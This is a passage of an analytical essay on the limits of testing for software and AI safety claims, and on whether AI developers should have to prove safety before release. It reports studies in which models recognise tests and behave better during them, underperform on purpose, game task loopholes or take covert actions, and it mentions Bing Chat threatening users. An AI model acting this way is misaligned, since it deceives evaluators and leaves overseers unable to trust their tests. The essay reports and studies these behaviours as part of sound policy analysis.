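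Faster testing helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently in real use. A system that receives one input a month could complete the equivalent test in 16 days at a tenth of a second per trial. A flight control system receives about ten inputs a second or more, so trials of that length would save no time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe. An observer with no prior opinion, who has watched a program run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, should put the chance that it survives another *t* hours at

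*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it is as likely as not to fail within the next 1,000. An observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to expect even odds of it surviving another billion. An observer who starts out confident in the program needs less testing, but must support that confidence with other evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini also cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A test programme will miss nearly all of these. But if customers run 10,000 copies, each such bug will show up about twice a year.

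Redundancy can make software more reliable, but how much depends on whether the redundant versions fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of the same program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority. At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours if the versions fail independently. If they don't, Butler and Finelli calculate that it could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

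John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested this assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult, so separate teams tend to get the same ones wrong. Testing can expose this problem in fairly unreliable programs but cannot rule it out in very reliable ones. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not detect a joint failure.

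Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected the reading, common among those who cite the two papers, that software reliability cannot be measured beyond some fixed level. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how confident the decision-maker needs to be. Faster computers had also made it possible to simulate far more testing than in 1993, though the main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the test results is correct. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that a developer who merely follows a standard in such a case may miss chances to reduce the risk.

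### What fills the gap

One solution is to rely less on the software. Guidelines for British nuclear power in the early 1990s did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times the plant needed it. By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure would support that figure, and a simulator can run that many emergencies. Separate equipment then has to provide the rest of the plant's protection.

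Aviation authorities have approved systems whose reliability they could not measure. According to *design for validation*, a British official admitted that his authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. Such approvals rely on other kinds of evidence, each of which rests on an assumption.

| Evidence | What it adds to testing | What one has to assume |
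|---|---|---|
| Design analysis, including mathematical proof | It can cover situations that no test reaches | The description that engineers analysed matches the real product and its surroundings |
| Redundancy | Several things must go wrong at once | They do not have a common cause |
| Operating history | It supplies far more hours than a test programme | The new product and its use are similar enough to the old |
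| Margins | A product that survives extreme conditions should cope with normal ones | Failures become steadily more likely as conditions get harsher |

Safety margins work well for a lift rope. If the rope can hold ten times the load of a full lift, nobody needs to test it with every possible group of passengers. Software has no similar scale of stress, so a program may handle an extreme input correctly and then fail on an ordinary one.

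Operating history is the most direct substitute for testing, but it can mislead. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes out of service a year until a large outage in January 1990. A good record with a development method is even weaker evidence about the next product. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone with no prior opinion who has seen a method succeed in all ten previous projects should put the chance of success in the eleventh at 11/12. That leaves about an 8% chance of failure, which is far too high to support a claim that the chance is one in a billion.

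Proof tools have improved greatly since 1993, but a proof still cannot show that the specification is right. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that hardly anyone recorded how often a supposedly proved property turned out to be false. Combining several kinds of evidence justifies more confidence than any one kind alone, although Littlewood and Strigini expected the gain to be modest. An authority that approves a critical system on such evidence is also judging what risk is acceptable, which tests alone cannot determine.

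### Why the bound fails for AI models

A developer could run 3,000 safety tests on an AI model, find no failures and use the rule of three to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. That would be a weak claim for a model that handles millions of conversations a day. It would also probably be wrong, because the rule applies only if the tests are a random sample of later use.

Users don't word their requests the way testers do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute found a gap of 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts. A test that used only one kind of phrasing could badly misestimate sycophancy for users who prefer the other.

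Attackers' prompts are even less like a random sample, because attackers search for one that works. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. A test of 3,000 random prompts has about a 0.3% chance of finding one. But an attacker who finds one can post it online, and the safeguards will then fail close to 100% of the time for everyone who copies it.

Developers also replace their models every few months, and a clean test record applies only to the version tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when the UK institute asked models after a task whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, recognised 45.5%. The same version can also behave differently when customers change its settings. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that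 models tended to exploit loopholes in their tasks slightly more often when they put more effort into reasoning, though the size of the effect varied a lot between models.

The comparison of the two Claude versions also shows how a test can miss an ability. Recognition rose, but the rate at which the models mentioned unprompted that they were in a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who watched only for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was worse at spotting tests. A tester can similarly underestimate a dangerous ability by asking in the wrong way or withholding a useful tool. Some models may also hold back. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites research in which frontier models selectively underperformed and training against such behaviour only partly worked.

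A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its models and found signs of such recognition in about 26% of problems from a common coding benchmark and 16% from a test of destructive coding, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. Vishwarupe and colleagues compare these figures with another test, in which a model said it was being tested in only about 9% of transcripts. Counting such statements may therefore miss many cases in which a model recognises a test.

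If models recognised tests at random, it would not matter much. A developer could discard 26% of its 3,000 tests, and the remaining 2,220 would still give a bound of 1 in 740. But models are likely to recognise the most important tests more often. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks in question arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real life, so a model given such a task could reasonably suspect that it was being tested.

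More tests of the same kind would not help. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One always behaves well when a situation looks like a test and never otherwise, while the other behaves well half the time everywhere. If half of the trials look like tests, both models score 50%, however many trials the evaluator runs. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to measure behaviour separately in the two settings. In another example, a model deceives people in 5% of tests, below the 10% limit. If being in a test suppresses deception by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%.

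Researchers disagree about how much a model's behavior changes when it thinks it is being tested. A model took more covert actions when OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation company, suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they added such reasoning. But in an experiment on models with publicly available weights, adding or removing such reasoning had at most a small effect on their answers. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers* suggests that models misbehave in some experiments partly to please researchers who seem to expect it, in which case some tests would exaggerate the danger.

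Doubt about whether a model behaves the same way outside a test can be enough to make the test useless as proof. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test that the results were unreliable. That was an honest response, but a law that requires a favourable assessment before release would have to specify what happens when an evaluator declines to give one. Monitoring a model in use avoids some of these problems, but newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

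Tests are still good evidence of danger. If a model breaks into a simulated company network, it can do so at least under those conditions, even if its motives are unclear. A failure to break in is much weaker evidence that it can't.

### Evidence first or claims first

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the debate about verifying developers' safety claims has taken up the problem in the wrong order, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. No company has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good benchmark score may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on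 that benchmark.

Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence. Investigators would form hypotheses about the risk, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Competitors could then learn each other's methods in enough detail to copy them, which they can rarely do in private for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than the companies' employees do, could form their own views. Readers could also tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra still expects the industry to need common, enforceable standards, but thinks this evidence has to come first.

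METR's report on the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face shows the current limits of disclosure. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra accepts that limited staff and trade secrets will always prevent some evidence from being published.

Publication also depends on access, which the companies grant. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, reports that Anthropic has given six METR staff access close to that of its own risk teams and cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can remove material in agreed categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Before those terms were public, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that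 Anthropic could not revoke. The right to publish answers only part of this objection, since a company that dislikes a report could end the arrangement before the next one.

There is a good case for demanding structured claims before the science improves. Published results alone do not show which ones the developer relied on, or what would change its conclusions. A developer that has to write down a claim, its conditions and its evidence may discover that a test is missing. Littlewood and Strigini took the same view of software in 2011. They wanted engineers to state a level of confidence with every reliability claim, and they thought an argument was useful if it exposed weak grounds for confidence. They warned against falling back on schemes that reward compliance and give people little reason to learn.

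Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit that would narrow claims about a model to what the evidence supports, instead of producing scores. The auditor compares the model's behaviour in settings that look like tests with its behaviour in settings that resemble ordinary use. A claim that the model can do something usually still holds. A claim about how often it does so becomes weaker, and a claim that dangerous behaviour stays below some limit may turn out to be false. When the auditor cannot make the comparison, the claim remains undetermined.

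Suppose a model fails in all 600 attempts to break into a simulated network. Its developer could claim, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below 1 in 200 with these tools, these instructions and this amount of computing power. It would add that it had not tested the model with better tools or checked whether the model was trying. An outsider with access could repeat the test and refute this claim, but could not do the same for a statement that the risk is "very low".

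Companies have a reason to prefer the vaguer statement. Neely reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. The allegations are untested, but a company's lawyers may conclude that the safest claim is one that no court could find false. So precise claims will probably remain rare unless a law or regulator requires them.

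Cotra's objection is strongest against demands for a single overall claim, such as a yearly probability of losing control of AI. Even a long list of true, narrow claims would not establish that probability, and a developer required to state one today would largely have to guess.

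## Whether AI developers should carry the burden of proof

Most current AI law lets developers release a new model before anyone knows how dangerous it is, so the public bears the risk of that uncertainty. Many people who worry about advanced AI want the opposite default, under which a developer must show that a model is safe enough before releasing it.

### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed proposal in which a regulator would list categories of large-scale risk, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and set a maximum probability for each. The developer would have to show that its work keeps every risk below the limit. A lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. The proposal combines affirmative proof with a safety case, in which the developer argues that it meets the regulator's limits.

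Wasil and colleagues suggest illustrative limits of 1 in 100,000 on the chance of widespread loss of control and 1 in 1,000 on the chance of an economic shock that society is unprepared for. A real limit would also have to specify which models and what period it covers. If the 1 in 100,000 limit applied to each model each year, and 20 models were in use for ten years, the combined chance of losing control could be as high as 1 in 500. If it applied to the whole industry for all time, it would be far stricter.

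A developer could present evidence about the model's behaviour, internal workings and training. In one proposed test, testers prepare models that give identical answers, although some would disobey instructions if they inferred that nobody was watching. The developer has to identify the deceptive models by examining only their internal workings. The regulator could also ask about the developer's security against theft, its emergency plans and its safety culture, which international teams already assess at nuclear plants.

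The same idea had come up earlier in an online discussion about testing models for dangerous abilities. Some evaluators seemed to assume that a model was safe if they could not show that it was dangerous. The critic who started the discussion wanted developers to produce evidence of safety and a government or government-approved body to review it. The critic also suggested a standard of proof similar to "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal trials.

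Requiring approval before AI systems are released has had support inside the industry and among the public. *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI telling the US Senate that he supported risk assessments and licensing requirements. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) cites two polls in which 52% and 70% of respondents favoured having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does for drugs.

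Wasil and colleagues rely mainly on the size of the danger and on practice in other high-risk industries. A fuller argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers have most of the information about their models.
2. Developers profit from a release, while other people would bear much of the loss if it went badly.
3. Wrongly releasing a dangerous model can cost far more than wrongly delaying a safe one.
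4. Developers are able to meet the burden.
5. Therefore, developers should have to show that a model is safe enough before they release it.

### What developers know and what outsiders find

Developers know more about their own models than anyone else. Buhl and colleagues expect this to remain true even if the law requires companies to share information, because some of what engineers know is hard to put into a report.

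The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a risk. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, gives the example of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the American law on industrial chemicals. Under the 1976 version, EPA had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it. Companies had no routine duty to test their chemicals, and a test that revealed a danger could lead to regulation or a lawsuit, so they had good reason not to test. After 35 years, there were basic toxicity data for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that had gone on sale, and EPA had restricted just five under its main power. The European Union requires basic data before a company may sell a chemical in quantities of ten tons or more. Congress strengthened the American law in 2016.

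Outsiders who suspect a danger often cannot get the evidence to prove it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) surveys 24 American proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence. The courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. People who want access have to explain why they need it, which they often can't do without seeing the code.

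But a developer that holds the evidence is not always the best judge of it. In a New Jersey case, a court gave a defendant access to TrueAllele's code partly because of what outsiders had found in a similar program, FST. An audit of FST's code revealed that the program left out some of the DNA data, which its documentation did not make apparent. Excluding that data later turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The court also noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven studies offered as proof that the program worked.

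Developers' better information is therefore a good reason to make them produce evidence and let outsiders examine it, but a weaker reason to make them persuade a regulator. Sapper drew the same distinction for American agencies.

### Who gains and who loses

People other than developers also gain from a release. A patient whose doctor finds the right diagnosis with a model's help may benefit far more than the company that sold it. The imbalance is mostly in the losses. If a company worth $500 billion caused a disaster that cost $5 trillion, other people would bear 90% of the loss even if the company paid out everything it had.

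Nuclear power has the same problem. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that since 1957 American law has capped the industry's liability for accidents at the most that insurers will cover. The cap helps victims get paid quickly, but it does not limit the damage. Sachs accepts that lawsuits and contracts often deal well with identifiable risks to a few people. But they work badly when the harm is widespread or its cause is hard to trace, so checking in advance makes more sense in those cases.

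*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that under companies' current safety frameworks, the developer chooses which risks to consider, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards to be sufficient, and so decides on society's behalf which risks are tolerable. This is a strong argument for taking the final decision away from the developer. But a law could give that decision to a judge and still make the government prove that the model was dangerous, as Anthropic's draft bill would. The case for putting the burden on the developer depends more on whether it is worse to allow a dangerous model or to block a safe one.

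### The cost of waiting

A developer can release a delayed model later, but nobody can undo a pandemic that a model helped cause, or retrieve a model's files once others have copied them. If a wrong release is much worse than a wrong delay, even a modest probability of danger justifies refusing release. But delay also harms people, as critics of slow drug approval have long argued.

Suppose a model would help doctors and researchers save 2,000 lives a year, and reviewing it would delay its release by six months. The delay would lead to 1,000 deaths. Suppose also that the model might contribute to a disaster that kills 10 million people. If the chance of this is 1 in 1,000, the expected death toll from releasing the model is 10,000, and the review is worthwhile if it would remove more than a tenth of the risk. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected toll is 100, and even a perfect review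 would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

The result changes again if the disaster could kill all eight billion people, since a 1 in 100,000 chance of that amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. So the premise about mistakes is plausible for the worst dangers, but only if the review can detect them. A slow review that misses most dangers still causes all the harm of delay and brings few of the benefits.

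Delay may also favour less careful companies. If a careful developer has to wait, and half of its users switch to a rival whose model is three times as dangerous while the rest go without, the total risk rises by half. A law that covers every model on sale in a country would largely prevent such switching within that country, but a rival abroad could still get ahead. The objection is strongest when a small country acts alone and weaker when the rule applies in a market that no large developer could afford to leave.

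A company that has to wait to release a model may also keep using it internally. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their most advanced systems for long periods to speed up their own research, where regulators can't see them. *Frontier AI Regulation* considers requiring a licence to develop a model as well as one to release it, partly because someone could steal a model before it goes on sale. A burden of proof that applies only to sales would not address either risk.

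### Whether the demand amounts to a ban

The premise that developers can meet the burden is the hardest to defend. In the online discussion, critics objected that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like, so a law requiring one would ban AI development. If officials enforced the law loosely, they might accept proof of something narrow, such as that a model never uses a racial slur, or accept thousands of pages that only a large company could afford to write.

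Wasil and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the evidence they want. In 2024 they knew of no case in which research on a model's inner workings had meaningfully strengthened an argument for its safety, no way to guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately, and few formal guarantees of safety for frontier models.

Methods for building safety cases for frontier AI models are still immature. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls them "nascent". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) considers the existing work influential but tries to give it new foundations, drawing on established practice in safety engineering.

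Even a developer that accepts the burden voluntarily may not know how to meet it. Anthropic promised to write an "affirmative case" once a model could do all the work of one of its junior remote researchers. The case would explain how the company had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic's policy did not define how effective the safeguards had to be or set out a process for gathering evidence that they were effective enough.

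One reply from supporters of the burden is that the standard of proof can vary. MacLeod, in *Unifying the Precautionary Principle*, points out that shifting the burden of proof is different from imposing a ban, and that the burden can range from showing that a risk is not unreasonable to showing that no harm will occur. But if the default is no release, a burden that nobody can meet has the same effect as a ban, so the reply works only if regulators choose a standard that some models can pass. A developer can probably show that a weak model lacks a dangerous ability, but would struggle to show that a very capable one will never misuse an ability it has. *Frontier AI Regulation* would accordingly require licences only for the riskiest activities, where other forms of regulation seem inadequate.

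Regulators could also give temporary or limited permission. Sachs proposes "offramps", which would let a manufacturer keep selling a hazardous chemical if it could show that people can use it safely. An AI developer might offer a model to 10,000 vetted users for 90 days and record what happened. If each user had ten conversations a day and none went seriously wrong, that would be nine million conversations without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate for similar users would probably be below 1 in 3 million. With a billion conversations a day after general release, that would still allow more than 300 failures a day, and the new users might be less careful or more hostile. A trial period can therefore reveal common problems, but it can't rule out a rare disaster. It also wouldn't work for a model whose files anyone can download, because the developer can't take those back after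 90 days.

Others accept that the burden may be impossible to meet for now and regard this as a reason to wait. On this view, if engineers cannot show that a bridge will stand, the city should keep it closed, even if no bridge of that kind has ever met that standard. Wasil and colleagues strongly agree with guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, that where catastrophic risks are present, development should stop "until risks can be sufficiently managed". Their own proposal, affirmative safety, goes further because it requires a developer to wait until it has shown that catastrophic risks are low enough, whereas NIST's advice applies when such risks are present.

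The bridge comparison is persuasive only if there is already a serious reason to suspect danger. People know that badly built bridges fall down, but they disagree about whether AI systems could escape human control. If ignorance alone were a sufficient reason to stop a new technology, it would stop almost all of them. Supporters of waiting therefore need some evidence that the threat is credible before they can demand proof of safety. American pesticide law similarly requires the objector to present a case first.

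A burden of proof that no developer can meet may also fail to keep any product off the market. Officials under pressure to approve a valuable product may accept weak evidence, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that inadequate safety cases might sometimes pass review. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear regulation in Japan before the Fukushima accident, where formal compliance hid the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. A law that demands more than anyone can prove might lead officials and developers to overlook such facts too, and the public would believe someone had proved the product safe.

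### Sunstein and Sachs on precaution

Environmental lawyers have debated similar questions for decades under the name of the precautionary principle. Under the weak form of the principle, regulators need not wait for full scientific certainty before acting against a serious threat. Most countries endorsed this at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. The strong form also shifts the burden of proof to the proponent of a risky activity. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists called for this in 1998 at a meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin.

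The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form, and in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) he calls it sensible not to treat a lack of decisive evidence as a reason to refuse regulation. He objects that the strong form gives officials no way to choose, because regulating, doing nothing, and every step in between all create risks, so the principle forbids every option. He sets out this objection at more length in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). For example, banning genetically modified crops might protect an ecosystem, but it might also leave people hungry.

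Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people overlook some risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they tend to believe nature is harmless. They also focus on dangers that come easily to mind, picture a terrible outcome without asking how likely it is, and neglect the side effects of regulation. Someone who imagines an AI-designed plague may not think of the patients whom a delayed model would have helped.

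Sachs replies that Sunstein attacks an extreme version of the precautionary principle that almost nobody defends. In Sachs's version, regulation should be the default when an activity poses a serious threat, even if the science is uncertain, and the person who wants to go ahead has to overcome that default. Legislators still choose the standard, which need not be zero risk, and they could let a company go ahead if it showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. The default could also be a warning label or a limit on use instead of a ban.

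American law already applies such a rule to new drugs, pesticides and hazardous waste sites, and Sachs sees no sign that it has paralysed anyone. Critics say that a strong precautionary principle would have blocked antibiotics. Sachs replies that drug companies have developed them under such a system since the 1940s. This reply is weaker for early antibiotics than for later ones, because the default favoured the seller until 1962.

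Sunstein is right that "avoid risk" gives no guidance, but a rule about who has to prove what does give guidance. An official who is not persuaded knows to refuse the licence or impose the statute's default restriction. Sachs's defence succeeds by leaving the hardest questions to the legislature, which must decide which threats are serious and how much proof is enough. Sunstein's point about risks on both sides applies fully to those decisions, since a legislature that ignores the harm delay can cause will probably set the standard of proof too high.

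The two positions are closer on catastrophes. Sachs reports that Sunstein has endorsed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which governments should address worst-case dangers if doing so is not hugely expensive and does not divert resources from more pressing problems. Sachs finds this too narrow, because preventing a catastrophe is usually expensive. Someone who accepted Sunstein's principle could still support placing the burden of proof on developers of the few most dangerous AI models, if the reviews were short and other models could go on sale without them.

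### The case for asking only for reasons

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) also make a serious argument for explanation duties in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it, such as a duty to assess risks and report the results. A lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone restrictions on what developers may do, but it is a reason to adopt rules about how they work quickly, because the reports supply the missing evidence.

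Without such a duty, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website warning that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a design flaw may later help someone who sues the company. *Operational Agency* (2026) confirms that in American product liability cases, lawyers can use a company's own safety reports to prove what it knew or could have foreseen. Voluntary disclosure is selective for the same reason. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong.

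A duty to explain can also adapt quickly. A developer that discovers a new kind of attack can revise its explanation within days, while a regulator may need years to amend a technical rule. Explaining risks usually costs less than winning approval, and it avoids the deaths and lost opportunities that delay causes. Casper and colleagues add that major developers have already promised to do much of the work. Kierans and colleagues argue that good records can save a company money by reducing its exposure to lawsuits, though they rely partly on interviews about nuclear operators, whose insurers know the risks much better than AI developers' insurers do.

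Officials also learn from reading explanations. Buhl and colleagues suggest that governments could at first require safety cases without the power to reject them, and add that power later if future models seem dangerous enough. Anthropic's position has developed similarly. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Dario Amodei in January describing transparency legislation as "the right place to start", and by June the company was arguing that transparency was no longer enough.

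The main weakness of an explanation duty is that it leaves the decision with the company that profits from it. The company can hire good writers, who may make a weak safeguard sound better than an honest account of a strong one would. British boards that departed from their governance code often gave reasons that any company could have given. The threat of lawsuits also encourages vague wording. Casper and colleagues would let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors, which should make vague documents stand out unless the competitors' documents are just as vague.

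Casper and colleagues also answer the worry that reporting duties will lead to heavier regulation later. They say this would happen only if the evidence persuaded legislators, which is how democracy is supposed to work. That is a good answer to companies, but people who fear a disaster may have the opposite worry, that nobody will act on the reports. Reporting a danger helps only if someone with the power to stop the work reads the report and is willing to use that power. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before its tenth killed the crew, and Casper and colleagues note that the earlier successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

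### Which conditions favour each duty

The arguments for and against putting the burden of proof on developers depend on circumstances that vary between products. Buhl and colleagues think most of the conditions that favour safety cases over specific rules probably hold for frontier AI, but they call one condition, high risk, only "possible" because experts disagree about it. A similar comparison can include duties to explain residual risk.

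| Duty | Conditions that favour it | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative proof against a fixed test | Experts agree on what makes the product safe, and different products fail in similar ways | The product passes but has a danger that the test does not cover |
| Safety case that a regulator must accept | Harm could be severe or irreversible, products differ, and reviewers are skilled enough to find faults | A weak argument passes, or a safe product waits too long |
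| Explanation duty | Evidence is thin, harm is limited or reversible, and an authority can act quickly if the reasons are poor | The company proceeds on poor reasons and nobody stops it |

The most capable models could cause severe harm that may be irreversible, which favours placing the burden of persuasion on the developer. But the evidence is thin and few outsiders can judge it, which favours requiring an explanation while the science improves. A legislature could require an explanation for all frontier models, and shift the burden of persuasion to the developer once tests showed that a model had a specific dangerous ability, such as helping amateurs make a biological weapon. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards against that danger were good enough, which is narrower and more manageable than proving that the model is safe in general.

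This arrangement would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, like the chemical companies that preferred not to test. The law would therefore have to require the tests and let outsiders run some of them. The arrangement would also offer little protection against an ability that a model could hide from its testers. Anyone who considers that danger likely and catastrophic has a reason to put the burden on the developer from the start, even though this would delay many models that would have done no harm.
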